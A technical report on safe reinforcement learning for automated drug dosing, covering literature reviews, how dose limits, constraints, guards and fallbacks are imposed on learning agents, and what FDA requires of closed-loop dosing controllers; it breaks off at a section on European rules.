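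### Hundreds of medical studies, but how many consider risk?

Newer reviews show that reinforcement learning itself is common in medical research. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib et al., 2025) searched medical and technical databases for work on healthcare and kept 246 of 350 articles. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert et al., 2025) covered only precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the patient, and dynamic treatment regimes. From 1,594 articles, it kept 46, including studies of insulin, warfarin and sepsis treatment.

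| Review | Subject | Years | Where they searched | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos-Arias and colleagues | Safe reinforcement learning in any field | 2017–2022 | Six general and technical libraries, AI venues only | 72, one of them medical |
| Perera and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in healthcare | 2020–2025 | Medical and technical databases | 246 |
| Frommeyer and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for tailored or multistage treatment | 2014–2024 | PubMed, MEDLINE and Web of Science | 46 |

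These totals depend heavily on each review's rules for including papers. Perera and colleagues included work on diagnosis, robots and hospital operations, while Frommeyer and colleagues excluded studies with too little data and also selected papers for their impact and relevance.

The mapping by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues shows how much of safe reinforcement learning is medical, whereas the newer reviews show how much medical reinforcement learning there is. To measure the gap, someone would have to count the medical studies that explicitly account for risk. Published counts of those studies are hard to find, as are counts of studies that reached patients.

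Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, proposes that future reviews record this sort of information for every study, including whether anyone tested the policy prospectively, meaning on new patients. Zhao gives no numbers but says that researchers developed most policies in the literature from old records and tested few prospectively. The references include an early exception, a 2014 study of propofol dosing in human volunteers.

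Counting studies from summaries would be unreliable. Frommeyer and colleagues report that a sepsis agent by Wu and colleagues achieved a 97.81% survival rate on the MIMIC-III records, but this is an off-policy estimate, not a result from patients the agent treated. PowerED, another programme in the review, seems to have reached patients, but its agent divided counsellors' time among people at risk of opioid misuse and did not set doses.

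So the mapping exaggerates the gap, but the gap is probably real. Even by a generous count, only a handful of dosing studies from 2017 to 2022 deal explicitly with risk, out of a much larger medical literature.

### Nobody can experiment freely on patients

Most healthcare agents learn from existing records because, as Zhao writes, unsafe exploration is unacceptable. *SAFE_DTx*, a proposed framework for personalizing digital therapies, repeats the common advice to develop policies on existing data or in realistic simulations rather than by trial and error on patients.

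A comparison within healthcare supports this explanation. Researchers can cheaply and safely randomize the messages that phone apps send people about exercise, because a mistake is easy to reverse. Zhao notes that studies of such apps include randomization more often than studies of treatment do.

The ban on experiments also limits which safe reinforcement learning methods are useful. Of the 178 risk factors in the mapping, 90 involve only epistemic uncertainty, so an agent can learn to avoid the danger once it has explored enough. Many methods aim to make that exploration less harmful, but they are of little use to an agent that learns from a fixed set of hospital records and never explores.

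But the danger of experimenting cannot explain the gap by itself. It is also the main reason to want safe methods, and it has not kept researchers from working on self-driving cars, because they can crash the cars in simulation. Much of the work in the mapping is even further from real danger, with 67 of the 178 risk factors coming from abstract tasks in which nobody could get hurt. The ban on experiments is a serious obstacle mainly where researchers also lack a good simulator.

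### Are there too few simulators?

Safe reinforcement learning researchers tend to test their methods on tasks already available as software. The popular collections consist mostly of grid worlds, Atari games, and robot and vehicle control. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues urge researchers to look beyond these, for instance to systems that monitor health and administer treatment. Frommeyer and colleagues complain that medicine has few standard benchmarks for reproducing results.

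The distribution of dosing studies fits this explanation. Insulin accounts for most of the simulated work on safe dosing, and researchers who study it can use an open-source reimplementation of an established diabetes simulator. Risk-averse agents are hard to find for anaesthesia and chemotherapy, which have no equally established simulator in this literature. Work on surgery also suggests that safe methods have entered medicine where the task resembles robot control. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a method that learns the limits of safe movement and corrects any action that would cross them. Its developers tested it on cutting tissue and removing damaged tissue. Even for surgical robots, the review lists risk-sensitive designs such as CVaR among the central open problems.

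This is the best-supported explanation for a real gap, but the evidence is only a pattern. Insulin also attracts researchers because glucose monitors give a reading every few minutes and the danger of low glucose is obvious. Nor is a simulator enough to ensure more studies. Keramati and colleagues were using the diabetes simulator by 2019, yet the mapping includes no other medical paper from the following three years.

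### Restricted records and disputed rewards

Perera and colleagues point out that privacy rules and other regulations make medical data harder to obtain and share. Some diseases also have few patients. Frommeyer and colleagues note that rare cancers make up a fifth of all cancer diagnoses in the United States, and they doubt that each has enough patients to train an agent.

Restricted access helps explain which problems researchers choose. Zhao observes that studies of acute care commonly rely on one or two intensive care databases, which is one reason sepsis appears so often. But large datasets exist. Frommeyer and colleagues describe a study of steroid doses for sepsis with 23,106 intensive care admissions, and the Thai paper on resource allocation mentions a study of cholesterol treatment with 3.6 million months of data. Researchers who obtained these records could have used them to train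 a risk-averse agent as well as an ordinary one.

A shortage of data affects risk-averse agents more than other agents, since the worst outcomes make up only a small part of any dataset. Zhao adds that even millions of records may contain almost no evidence about a rare treatment in a rare condition. The shortage is therefore a plausible contributing cause of the small number of studies, though the reviews do not show that anyone abandoned a risk-averse agent for this reason.

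Disagreement about rewards is just as well documented. Zhao notes that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and that rewarding patients for taking their medicine ignores whether the medicine helps. Frommeyer and colleagues list side effects, convenience, cost and quality of life as goals that may conflict with survival.

This problem affects ordinary agents about as much as cautious ones. Suppose full recovery scores 1, death scores 0, and survival with lasting organ damage scores $w$, a value between 0 and 1 on which doctors disagree. Under treatment A, 90% of patients recover and 10% die. Under treatment B, 70% recover, 25% survive with organ damage and 5% die. The two comparisons are

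$$\text{mean: } 0.9 \text{ against } 0.7 + 0.25w, \qquad \text{CVaR at 25\%: } 0.6 \text{ against } 0.8w$$

B has the better mean if $w$ is above 0.8, and the better CVaR if $w$ is above 0.75. Doctors who cannot agree whether $w$ is 0.6 or 0.9 therefore cannot choose between A and B on either measure. But researchers have published hundreds of healthcare studies despite such disputes, so the disputes do not explain well why so few of the studies are risk-averse.

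The rewards that researchers choose may matter more. Many sepsis agents are rewarded only for survival or death, which leaves little to gain from a risk-averse method. That could explain why such methods are scarce in sepsis research, but it is conjecture.

### Harms that seldom happen

Some of the worst harms of a drug are rare, while the dangers in safe reinforcement learning experiments usually are not. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues could estimate a frequency for 143 of their risk factors:

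| Chance of the bad outcome when the agent takes a risky action | Risk factors |
|---|---|
| Certain | 112 |
| 50% to just under 100% | 15 |
| 25–50% | 3 |
| 10–25% | 9 |
| 1–10% | 4 |
| Under 1% | 0 |

Stepping into a hole in a grid world always ends in a fall, so the agent needs only a few falls to learn where the hole is. A normal dose of a blood thinner might cause a fatal bleed in one patient in several thousand, so a method that performs well in the grid world may be useless for choosing doses.

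The mismatch is real, but it isn't clear that it has kept researchers away from medicine. Rare dangers may instead be missing from the table because so few of the tasks are medical. Rarity is also a weak explanation in the case of insulin, since severe episodes were common enough in simulation for Keramati and colleagues to count them.

### Two groups of researchers

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning and in medicine have mostly worked apart, and the reviews are good evidence of this. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues kept only papers from AI venues. Frommeyer and colleagues excluded the large engineering library IEEE Xplore and arXiv, where AI researchers post much of their work, to focus on studies relevant to clinical practice. Their account of diabetes research names eight groups but omits Keramati and colleagues.

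Research on safe reinforcement learning deals mainly with machines. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) names self-driving cars and robots as the settings that create demand for safe methods. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes a medical example, in which an agent must respect a maximum dose and a limit on the risk of death. The survey concentrates on such constraints, which it calls the prevailing approach, rather than on the spread of outcomes. Constraints were also the most common approach in the mapping, with 18 papers.

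Few researchers apply a method from one field to another. In the mapping, 58 of the 72 papers tested their method in only one type of application, and the types of danger differed greatly between applications. A technique that keeps a robot away from a wall can't be used directly to dose a drug whose effect varies from patient to patient, so someone has to adapt it and then persuade doctors that the result makes sense.

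The separation certainly lowers the counts, because each group's reviews miss much of the other's work. It is harder to tell whether it also lowers the number of risk-averse dosing agents. Medical researchers may not know the methods, or they may know them and prefer simpler precautions, such as a maximum dose. Repeating the mapping's search with PubMed, broader search terms and no restriction on venue would at least help distinguish undercounting from a real shortage. Finding dozens of dosing studies that treat risk explicitly would show that undercounting explains most of the gap, while finding only a few more would leave a real shortage to explain.

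## How are dose limits and other safety rules imposed on a learning agent?

A maximum dose is easy to state and check, but a designer still has to decide how to enforce it. The reward can penalize doses above the maximum, the program can remove them from the agent's choices, a constraint can limit how often the agent gives them, or a separate program can lower them before they reach the patient. Depending on the method, the same rule can be absolute or only weakly discourage high doses.

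### Scoring harm in the reward

Paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, reduces the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors grade this side effect, neutropenia, from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening). Patients with some neutropenia tend to live longer than patients with none, so grade 0 suggests that the dose was too low to work well. Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*, trained an agent on virtual patients to choose a dose for each of six three-week cycles. It receives this reward after each cycle:

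$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{grade } 0\\ +1 & \text{grades } 1, 2 \text{ and } 3\\ -2 & \text{grade } 4\end{cases}$$

The researchers penalized grade 4 more than grade 0 because they prioritized avoiding immediate danger to life over the longer-term benefit. But the agent will still choose a dose that causes some grade 4 if it prevents enough grade 0. Suppose a low dose leaves 20% of patients at grade 0 and the rest at grades 1–3, for a mean reward of 0.6. A higher dose that leaves nobody at grade 0 but causes grade 4 in a share $p$ of patients has a mean reward of $1-3p$. The agent will choose the higher dose as long as $p$ is below 13.3%. To lower that threshold to 2%, the designer would have to change the score for grade 4 from −2 to −19.

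The agent produces a fixed decision tree that gives a dose for each combination of sex, age, initial neutrophil count and earlier grades, so doctors could at least inspect the tree before anyone used it. Maier and colleagues also propose an alternative that uses the patient's own blood counts to estimate the risk of leaving the target range, then picks the dose that minimizes a weighted version of this risk.

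Designers can also attach a penalty to the wrong event. Dofetilide treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a fatal one, so US patients must spend the first three days of treatment under heart monitoring. *Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide* (Levy, Biswas and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 354 patients, 44 of whom had to stop the drug. At each dose, the agent either keeps the amount the same or reduces it. The reward is −10 for the last dose before the drug is stopped and 0 for every other dose.

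Making this penalty larger would not change the agent's choices. Every other reward is zero, so a penalty of −1,000 instead of −10 would multiply all the agent's estimates by 100 and leave their order the same. The penalty also applies to stopping the drug, not to the dangerous heart rhythm. The agent is therefore penalized 10 points when a doctor sensibly stops dofetilide, but receives no penalty when a patient stays on it despite worrying changes on the heart monitor.

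The agent agreed with the doctors on 96.1% of the dosing decisions in the test data, but a rule that never changed the dose would have agreed with them about 93% of the time. Agreement also measures how well the agent imitates doctors rather than how safe its doses are. Dose reductions were much more common in patients who later stopped the drug. Doctors presumably reduced the dose because these patients were already doing poorly, but an agent could learn from the records that reducing it causes treatment to fail.

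Penalizing toxicity usually reduces effectiveness. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) simulated early cancer trials, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. An agent penalized for severe side effects gave fewer patients a dose above that level than standard trial designs did, but it also gave fewer patients the right dose. It had the highest total reward, but only on a scale that gives credit for avoiding side effects.

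### Discouraging a dose or forbidding it

In sepsis treatment, vasopressors act within minutes. A sudden increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) checked whether a standard sepsis agent makes such jumps. The agent chooses among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. It went straight from zero to the top level or back at some point in 35% of 2,160 test patients, while doctors had done so in 2.6%.

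The researchers then told the agent how the dose had changed from the previous step and added a penalty to its training error:

$$\lambda \max\{|\text{change in dose}| - 0.75,\ 0\}$$

With the penalty, the share of patients with a dose change of 0.786 fell to 7.9%, still three times the doctors' figure. The penalty makes these jumps less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the agent can still choose any dose. It also doesn't apply to a jump from 0.04 to 0.786, because that change of 0.746 is just under the threshold. The percentages miss these slightly smaller jumps too, since they count only changes of 0.786. However, the researchers' graph of each patient's largest change does look much smoother overall.

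As written, the penalty may have little effect during training. It depends on which dose the network ranks highest, and a tiny adjustment to the network usually doesn't change which dose that is, so the training method gets little information about how to reduce the penalty. The added information about the previous change may account for much of the result.

The safer policy also lost about three quarters of the original policy's estimated advantage over the doctors. Using a model fitted to the records, Jia and colleagues estimated a value of 7.16 for the doctors, 10.9 for the original policy and 8.07 for the safer one, though estimates of this kind are unreliable for sepsis.

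Before the agent chooses a dose, a hard limit would remove every option that differs too much from the previous dose. The agent could then never make a forbidden jump, however it had trained. But the doctors made the largest jump in 57 patients, and some of those may have been emergencies in which a slow increase would have been worse. A limit on decreases could also stop a doctor from quickly withdrawing a drug that is causing an abnormal heart rhythm. A hard limit therefore needs separate values for increases and decreases, and a way for the doctor to override it.

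### A limit on the average

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess how large it should be. A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable amount of harm instead. Let $C$ be the total safety cost of a course of treatment, such as the hours a patient spends with dangerously low glucose, and let $d$ be the limit. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

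where $\pi$ is the policy. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of the most popular ways to define safety. One reason is that costs add up over time just as rewards do, so ordinary algorithms can handle both. The usual method turns the problem into a single score, the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big)\Big\}$$

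The agent improves its policy for the current penalty λ. The algorithm then raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below the limit, but never below zero.

Suppose an aggressive insulin policy has a mean return of −4 and an average of 0.5 hours of low glucose, a cautious one has −6 and 0.1 hours, and the limit is an average of 0.25 hours. If λ is the penalty per hour of low glucose, the aggressive policy scores higher when λ is below 5, and the cautious one scores higher when λ is above 5. Neither policy averages exactly 0.25 hours, so the best solution gives the aggressive policy to a random 37.5% of patients and the cautious one to the rest, for a mean return of −5.25. The algorithm finds the right penalty without guesswork, but the patients given the aggressive policy still average 0.5 hours of low glucose, twice the limit.

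A limit on an average still allows individual violations, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes for chemical plants. Wachi and colleagues compare this kind of limit with stricter ones. One limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during a course of treatment, and another limits the total in every course. The table applies all three to glucose below 3.0 mmol/L during one week of treatment, under two hypothetical policies.

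| Limit | Every patient is low for 15 minutes | One patient in 100 is low for 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 20 minutes | Met | Met |
| At most 2% of patients ever low | Broken | Met |
| No patient low for more than one hour | Met | Broken |

The average is 15 minutes in both columns. The limit on probability allows the worse policy and rejects the milder one, even though it looks stricter, because it depends only on how many patients go low and not on how long each one stays low. Only the limit on each patient's total rules out the 25-hour episode, but it is also the hardest to guarantee when patients respond unpredictably.

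The first two kinds of limit are linked because the probability of at least one unsafe reading can never exceed the expected number of unsafe readings. An agent that keeps the expected number at or below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability at or below 1%. Limiting the expected number can be very cautious. If a typical unsafe episode lasts an hour and the monitor takes a reading every five minutes, each episode contributes 12 unsafe readings, so the probability has to be below about 0.08% to satisfy the limit.

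### Keeping a sepsis agent close to the records

An agent that learns from patient records can appear to satisfy a safety constraint by choosing treatments the records don't cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two kinds of constraint. One limits the expected penalty for low oxygen saturation (below 92%) and low urine output (below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour). The other limits how often the agent goes beyond what the records cover. The study used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, and the agent could choose any amount of fluid and vasopressor every four hours.

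A "guardian" flags a combination of patient condition and treatment as unfamiliar if too few recorded cases resemble it. Unlike methods that only discourage rare doses, it also flags rare patient conditions, because a series of ordinary doses can still lead to a condition that the records hardly cover.

Without the guardian, the agent with limits on oxygen and urine changed its vasopressor dose about 12 times as much as doctors did and its fluids about 76 times as much, and almost none of its choices matched theirs. The limits gave little protection because they were checked in the agent's model of the patient, which was wrong in unfamiliar conditions. With the guardian, the agent's doses changed about as much as the doctors' doses and matched them 55% of the time.

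Yan and colleagues estimate mortality at 1.38% for the guarded agent and 6.32% for standard care, a relative reduction of 78%. No patient received the agent's treatment. The researchers simulated each patient's course from the records of similar patients, and the agent had trained in the same kind of simulator, so any confounding in the records affects both simulators. The abstract correctly describes the result as a reduction in "mortality estimates", which should not be read as lives saved.

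The reward also gives too little weight to improvements in the sickest patients. It is 1 divided by the SOFA score for organ failure, so improving a patient from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, while improving one from 20 to 10 raises it by only 0.05. An agent could learn a policy that lets very sick patients deteriorate seriously in exchange for small improvements in patients who are nearly well.

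The researchers prove that a policy within the limits very probably keeps to familiar situations, but the proof uses a different classifier from the faster one in the experiments, so the guarantee may not apply to the version tested. The guardian also works only during training and does not check each dose at the bedside, so a new patient with an unusual condition could still get a poor recommendation.

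### A model of the individual patient

A rule about a drug's level is hard to apply if nobody can measure that level. Heparin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding, and doctors can observe only its effect, by testing how long the blood takes to clot. They usually aim for a clotting time 1.5 to 2.5 times the patient's normal value and adjust the dose every four to six hours. Heparin's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it, is usually 60–90 minutes but ranges from 30 minutes to 2.5 hours across patients.

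A cap on each dose is the same for patients who clear the drug at different speeds, even though repeated doses build up more in those who clear it slowly. If a drug has a constant half-life in each patient, someone with a half-life of 30 minutes has 0.4% of a dose left after four hours, while someone with a half-life of 2.5 hours has 33% left. When both receive the same dose every four hours, the second patient's peak level eventually settles about 50% higher than the first's.

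He and Mintz (2023), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing*, start from known equations for how the body removes heparin and fit them to each patient's test results to estimate the current drug level and the patient's rate of removal. Because several estimates may be plausible, the program weights possible scenarios by how likely they are and plans doses that should keep clotting within range. It repeats the calculation after each new test.

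In a simulation with 25 patients, the best version kept clotting time in range 87.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a standard protocol based on body weight. The result is encouraging, but the simulation was small and the result depends on the equations, which may no longer describe a patient who starts bleeding or whose liver fails. He and Mintz also prove that the doses approach the best possible ones as test results accumulate. This proof offers little protection on the first day, when the program has only one or two test results and an overdose can cause a haemorrhage.

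### Guards between the agent and the patient

A program outside the agent can check every dose just before the patient gets it. This works even if the agent has learned something foolish, because the check does not depend on the agent's training. For insulin, a simple guard might give

$$\text{dose} = \min\big\{\text{agent's dose},\ \ \text{maximum dose},\ \ \text{limit on active insulin} - \text{active insulin}\big\}$$

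and nothing if the last term is negative. Active insulin is the part of earlier injections that has not yet taken effect. Without this term, doses can add up while each one stays below the cap. Suppose the cap is 6 units and the agent gives 5 units every hour, with each injection wearing off evenly over four hours. Right after the third injection, the patient has 11.25 units active. With a limit of 8 active units, the guard would allow 5 units, then 4.25, then about 2.3.

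The simulator that Kwon and colleagues built to test insulin agents has several rules of this kind. It rejects an injection if the glucose reading is below 3.9 mmol/L, if the previous injection was less than an hour ago, or if the patient has already had eight that day. Such rules depend on accurate, current inputs. The simulated sensor can read up to 10% too high, so a true glucose of 3.6 can appear as 3.96 and pass the check. When the signal drops out, the simulator repeats the last reading, and a rule that does not check the reading's age would treat it as current.

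Because insulin acts with a delay, a glucose of 6 mmol/L may look safe but be about to fall sharply from an earlier injection. Kwon and colleagues therefore add a "shield" that forecasts glucose for each of the agent's preferred doses and makes those with a dangerous forecast less likely to be chosen. Its lower limit is 4.4 mmol/L, about 0.6 above the usual threshold for low glucose.

They prove that if the forecast is too high by more than the margin with probability at most $\alpha$, a permitted dose keeps glucose above 3.9 mmol/L with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee covers one decision over the forecast period. With α = 1%, eight independent decisions a day could still produce low glucose on about 8% of days. The forecasts extend at most two hours, but insulin can act for longer. The forecasts were very accurate in the tests, with an average error of about 0.16 mmol/L,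 but they came from the simulator that had generated the training data.

The shield makes a dangerous dose less likely but does not rule it out. It stops using forecasts when glucose is between 3.3 and 4.4, because small forecast errors in that range made it recommend sugar repeatedly. Below 3.3, it blocks insulin and prescribes 15 grams of carbohydrate without using a forecast.

In simulated type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight algorithms and hardly changed it for the other two. In type 2 patients without a pump, it raised time in range for all eight, but glucose became more variable under three of them. With one algorithm, time in range rose by 4.5 points and the coefficient of variation rose by 4.4, so more time in range did not always mean steadier glucose.

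Fixed rules often did worse than no guard. A guard with fixed thresholds gave large corrections for high glucose, which caused lows. The lows triggered extra meals, which caused new highs. Each rule was reasonable, but together they made glucose swing widely. A guard therefore needs the same testing as the agent, and the two have to be tested together.

### A guarded infusion pump

*Transport physics‐informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps* (Chandran Suja, Detry and colleagues, 2025) describes working hardware with this kind of guard. A doctor sets the patient's dose, and the agent only controls the flow so that the dose arrives on time. In intensive care, several drugs often flow slowly through shared tubing, and a change at the pump can take more than 30 minutes to reach the patient. The agent speeds up the flow at first, then slows it down as the drug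 nears the end of the tube.

The reward penalizes abrupt changes and overshoots, and a simple program then enforces limits on the agent's commands. The limits cover each pump's flow rate, fluctuations in drug concentration, and how far delivery may exceed the set rate. In a laboratory test with food dyes instead of drugs, delivery reached 90% of the set rate in about 7.5 minutes with negligible overshoot. Manual methods took up to 40 minutes or overshot by as much as 200%.

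Some of these limits are more reliable than others. The program can always enforce a maximum flow rate because it controls the pump, but it uses a model of the tubing to estimate the amount of drug leaving the tube. If a nurse connects a drug to a different port without entering the change into the system, the program applies the overshoot limit to an incorrect estimate. Chandran Suja and colleagues say researchers still need to measure how often the guardrails trigger and how well the system recovers afterwards.

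### Handing over to a fixed protocol

When a sensor fails or the guard keeps correcting the agent, it may be safer to switch to a fallback, which gives control to a doctor or a fixed protocol. For paclitaxel, the protocol could be the standard dose based on body surface area, reduced by 20% after grade 4 neutropenia. A classifier like the guardian in the sepsis study could also trigger the fallback when a patient looks unlike anyone in the training data, though its developers did not use it that way.

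There is some evidence that simple rules can help when an agent performs poorly enough. Kwon and colleagues tested eight algorithms, and with the weakest one, their fixed-threshold guard could do better than the forecasting shield, because the shield mostly chooses among doses the agent already prefers.

The fallback must suit the drug, though. Switching everything off is a poor default for vasopressors, because blood pressure can collapse within minutes, and for insulin in type 1 diabetes, because the patient needs a steady supply. The protocol must also account for what the agent has already given. If it starts with a full dose of insulin just after the agent's last injection, the two doses together could cause an overdose. A fallback that triggers too often also loses the benefit of the agent. In the heparin simulation, it would mean returning to a protocol that keeps patients in range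 only 55.6% of the time.

### Which rules should be absolute?

A variance penalty cannot replace a dose limit, because a consistent overdose can produce rewards with no variance. If the chemotherapy-dosing agent gave so much paclitaxel that every patient had grade 4 neutropenia in all six cycles, every undiscounted return would be −12, and the variance of both the return and the per-step reward would be zero.

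A dose limit cannot replace a risk measure. Suppose every patient starts at a glucose of 12 mmol/L and gets 4 units of insulin, below a cap of 6. In nine patients out of ten, each unit lowers glucose by 1.5, so they reach 6.0. In the tenth, each unit lowers it by 2.4, so the same permitted dose takes glucose down to 2.4. A cap of about 3.4 units would keep the tenth patient at 3.9 and leave the others at about 6.9, only slightly higher than before. But the designer can only choose that cap by looking at how much patients' outcomes vary, and the most sensitive patient in the data may not be the most sensitive one the agent will ever treat.

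Hard limits suit quantities that the system controls or can check before it acts, such as the size of a single dose, the total daily dose, the time between doses, the flow rate of a pump and the age of the latest reading. Active insulin can also have a hard limit, as long as the system has a complete record of injections and assumes that insulin wears off slowly. No improvement in average reward should allow the agent to break these limits, so a guard outside the agent should enforce them. It also helps to apply the limits during training, so that the agent can learn to plan for having its doses reduced.

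A program cannot directly forbid bleeding, severe hypoglycaemia or grade 4 neutropenia. It can only choose doses that make them less likely or less severe, so these harms need a risk measure. CVaR of the harm, such as the average time with low glucose among the worst-affected 1% of patients, would detect the 25-hour episode that a limit on the average allows. When even a brief severe event is dangerous, it is also useful to limit the probability of any such event. Limits on the rate of dose change fall between direct prohibitions and risk measures. For vasopressors they should normally be firm, but a doctor must be able to exceed them in an emergency.

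## What must be shown before a dosing agent treats patients, and what have trials shown?

A system that doses patients automatically is a medical device under US and EU law, so its manufacturer needs clearance or approval before selling it. The rules depend mainly on what the system does and what harm it could cause, so a learned policy has to meet most of the same requirements as a hand-designed controller, plus a few about its training and later changes.

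### Recommending a dose or delivering it

US regulations separate software that recommends changes in insulin treatment (Innolitics, *21 CFR 862.1358*) from controllers that direct a pump to deliver insulin. Both categories are in class II, the middle of three risk classes, but each has its own requirements.

When software only recommends doses, a clinician can reject a bad one, but how much this protects patients depends on how often the software makes decisions. A clinician has time to question a sepsis agent that makes one recommendation every four hours. A propofol agent that decides every five seconds makes 720 decisions an hour, so a clinician can only watch the overall trend.

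People also tend to trust machines too much. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers systems that measure the patient and adjust treatment automatically. It warns of automation bias, in which users believe a machine without checking it, and of staff losing skills they no longer practise. If a manufacturer relies on users to notice danger and step in, the FDA recommends testing whether they can. The same test would make sense for software that only gives advice, because a doctor who accepts every recommendation adds no protection.

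### What FDA requires of an insulin controller

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the US requirements for software that calculates doses from glucose readings and sends them to a pump. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest risk class, unless FDA decides otherwise. FDA placed these controllers in class II in December 2019, after reviewing Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ. Later manufacturers can get clearance by showing that their controller is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) applies this category to Medtronic's software for predicting low glucose.

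To qualify for the lower risk class, the manufacturer must meet a list of "special controls". Its clinical data must represent the people who will use the device and the situations in which they will use it. The results must be "appropriate, as determined by FDA". The regulation sets no minimum number of patients, no target for time in range and no maximum rate of severe hypoglycaemia.

Other controls deal with practical failures that dosing simulators often leave out. The manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and that the controller handles data outside the expected limits. The controller must record its commands, alarms and malfunctions. A separate study must show that ordinary users can operate it safely. The label must warn against use in children unless evidence shows the controller is safe for them.

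The label must describe the device's safety, for example by giving the incidence of two rare harms, severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis, in the clinical study. FDA can also require the manufacturer to keep collecting data after the device goes on sale, to watch for rare adverse events, but only when it considers this necessary.

The special controls don't specify a measure of variability, so a manufacturer could satisfy the wording without reporting the coefficient of variation of glucose or the results for the tenth of patients with the worst glucose control. FDA could still ask for these figures, since it decides which clinical performance is appropriate. But the controls give a company no explicit credit for training its agent to maximize CVaR.

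### Overshoot, oscillation and the worst foreseeable case

The closed-loop guidance also applies to drugs such as propofol and vasopressors. It is not binding, but it covers variability much more fully than the insulin regulation does. FDA asks manufacturers to determine how responses differ between patients and how one patient's response changes over time. It then asks them to test the device under normal conditions and the worst they can foresee, such as a noisy sensor, a failing pump or the addition of a second drug.

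FDA recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers, or an equivalent method. The manufacturer specifies how the patient's measurements should respond to the controller, including response time, settling time, overshoot and lasting deviation from the target. For example, if a doctor lowers the bispectral index target from 60 to 40 and the index falls to 34 before settling at 41, the overshoot is 6 points and the lasting deviation is 1 point. FDA also suggests reporting the time spent within a set range, for instance compared with a control group, and including graphs that would reveal oscillation.

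These measures describe swings during one patient's treatment, so they are closer to per-step reward variance than to return variance. The manufacturer repeats the tests across a range of patients to learn how outcomes differ between them. The guidance doesn't prescribe a summary of the worst results, such as CVaR. Its approach resembles the worst-case score for an agent, except that the manufacturer decides which bad cases are foreseeable. This keeps remote possibilities from dominating the design, but unforeseen dangers go untested.

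Another recommended standard, ISO 14971, covers risk management. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, and monitors whether the precautions work. A fatal overdose belongs in this analysis even if no trial patient had one. But the manufacturer has to estimate its probability mostly from engineering tests, simulations and experience with similar devices, and the estimate may be little better than an educated guess.

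The guidance also warns that a controller may keep a measurement so steady that nobody notices the patient deteriorating. For example, a vasopressor system could hold blood pressure at its target while the dose it needs keeps rising, and the blood pressure alarm would never sound. FDA therefore recommends that the screen show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. A variance penalty could make this danger worse, since a reward based only on blood pressure would have almost no variance in this example.

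Simulations can supplement animal and clinical studies, and sometimes replace them. FDA expects that the patient model used for the final evaluation will generally differ from the one used to design the controller. Many of the simulated dosing studies described above would not meet this expectation, because they trained and tested their agents in the same simulator. FDA also recommends checking the patient model against data that were not used to build it.

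The guidance covers machine learning only briefly. It calls for a description of the model, its training and its data, and an explanation of how the patients in the data represent those the device will treat. It gives no specific advice on designing a learned controller and suggests discussing the plans with FDA early. The description should include the reward, since a reviewer who sees only average performance might miss that the agent's learned policy allows a rare but severe harm.

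### Changing a policy after approval

A fixed policy can give different doses when readings differ, but its rule for choosing them stays the same. A policy that keeps learning changes that rule, so its next patient may get a treatment that nobody has tested.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can have planned changes reviewed along with its original application. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. After the review, it can make these changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some other changes still require a new application.

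A plan for an insulin agent might let the company retrain it every year on new patient records, while keeping the same inputs and maximum dose. The company could release the new version only if it passed a fixed set of tests, including limits on time below range and on CVaR. Such a plan suits scheduled retraining much better than an agent that changes after every patient, because the company would have to test each of those changes before the next patient arrived.

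Comparing each new version with the original, rather than with the previous version, would prevent small increases in risk from adding up. Suppose each version may increase time with low glucose by up to 0.2 percentage points over the previous one. After five updates, the total could have risen by a full percentage point, a quarter of the recommended 4% limit for most adults, without any version failing its test.

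### The European rules

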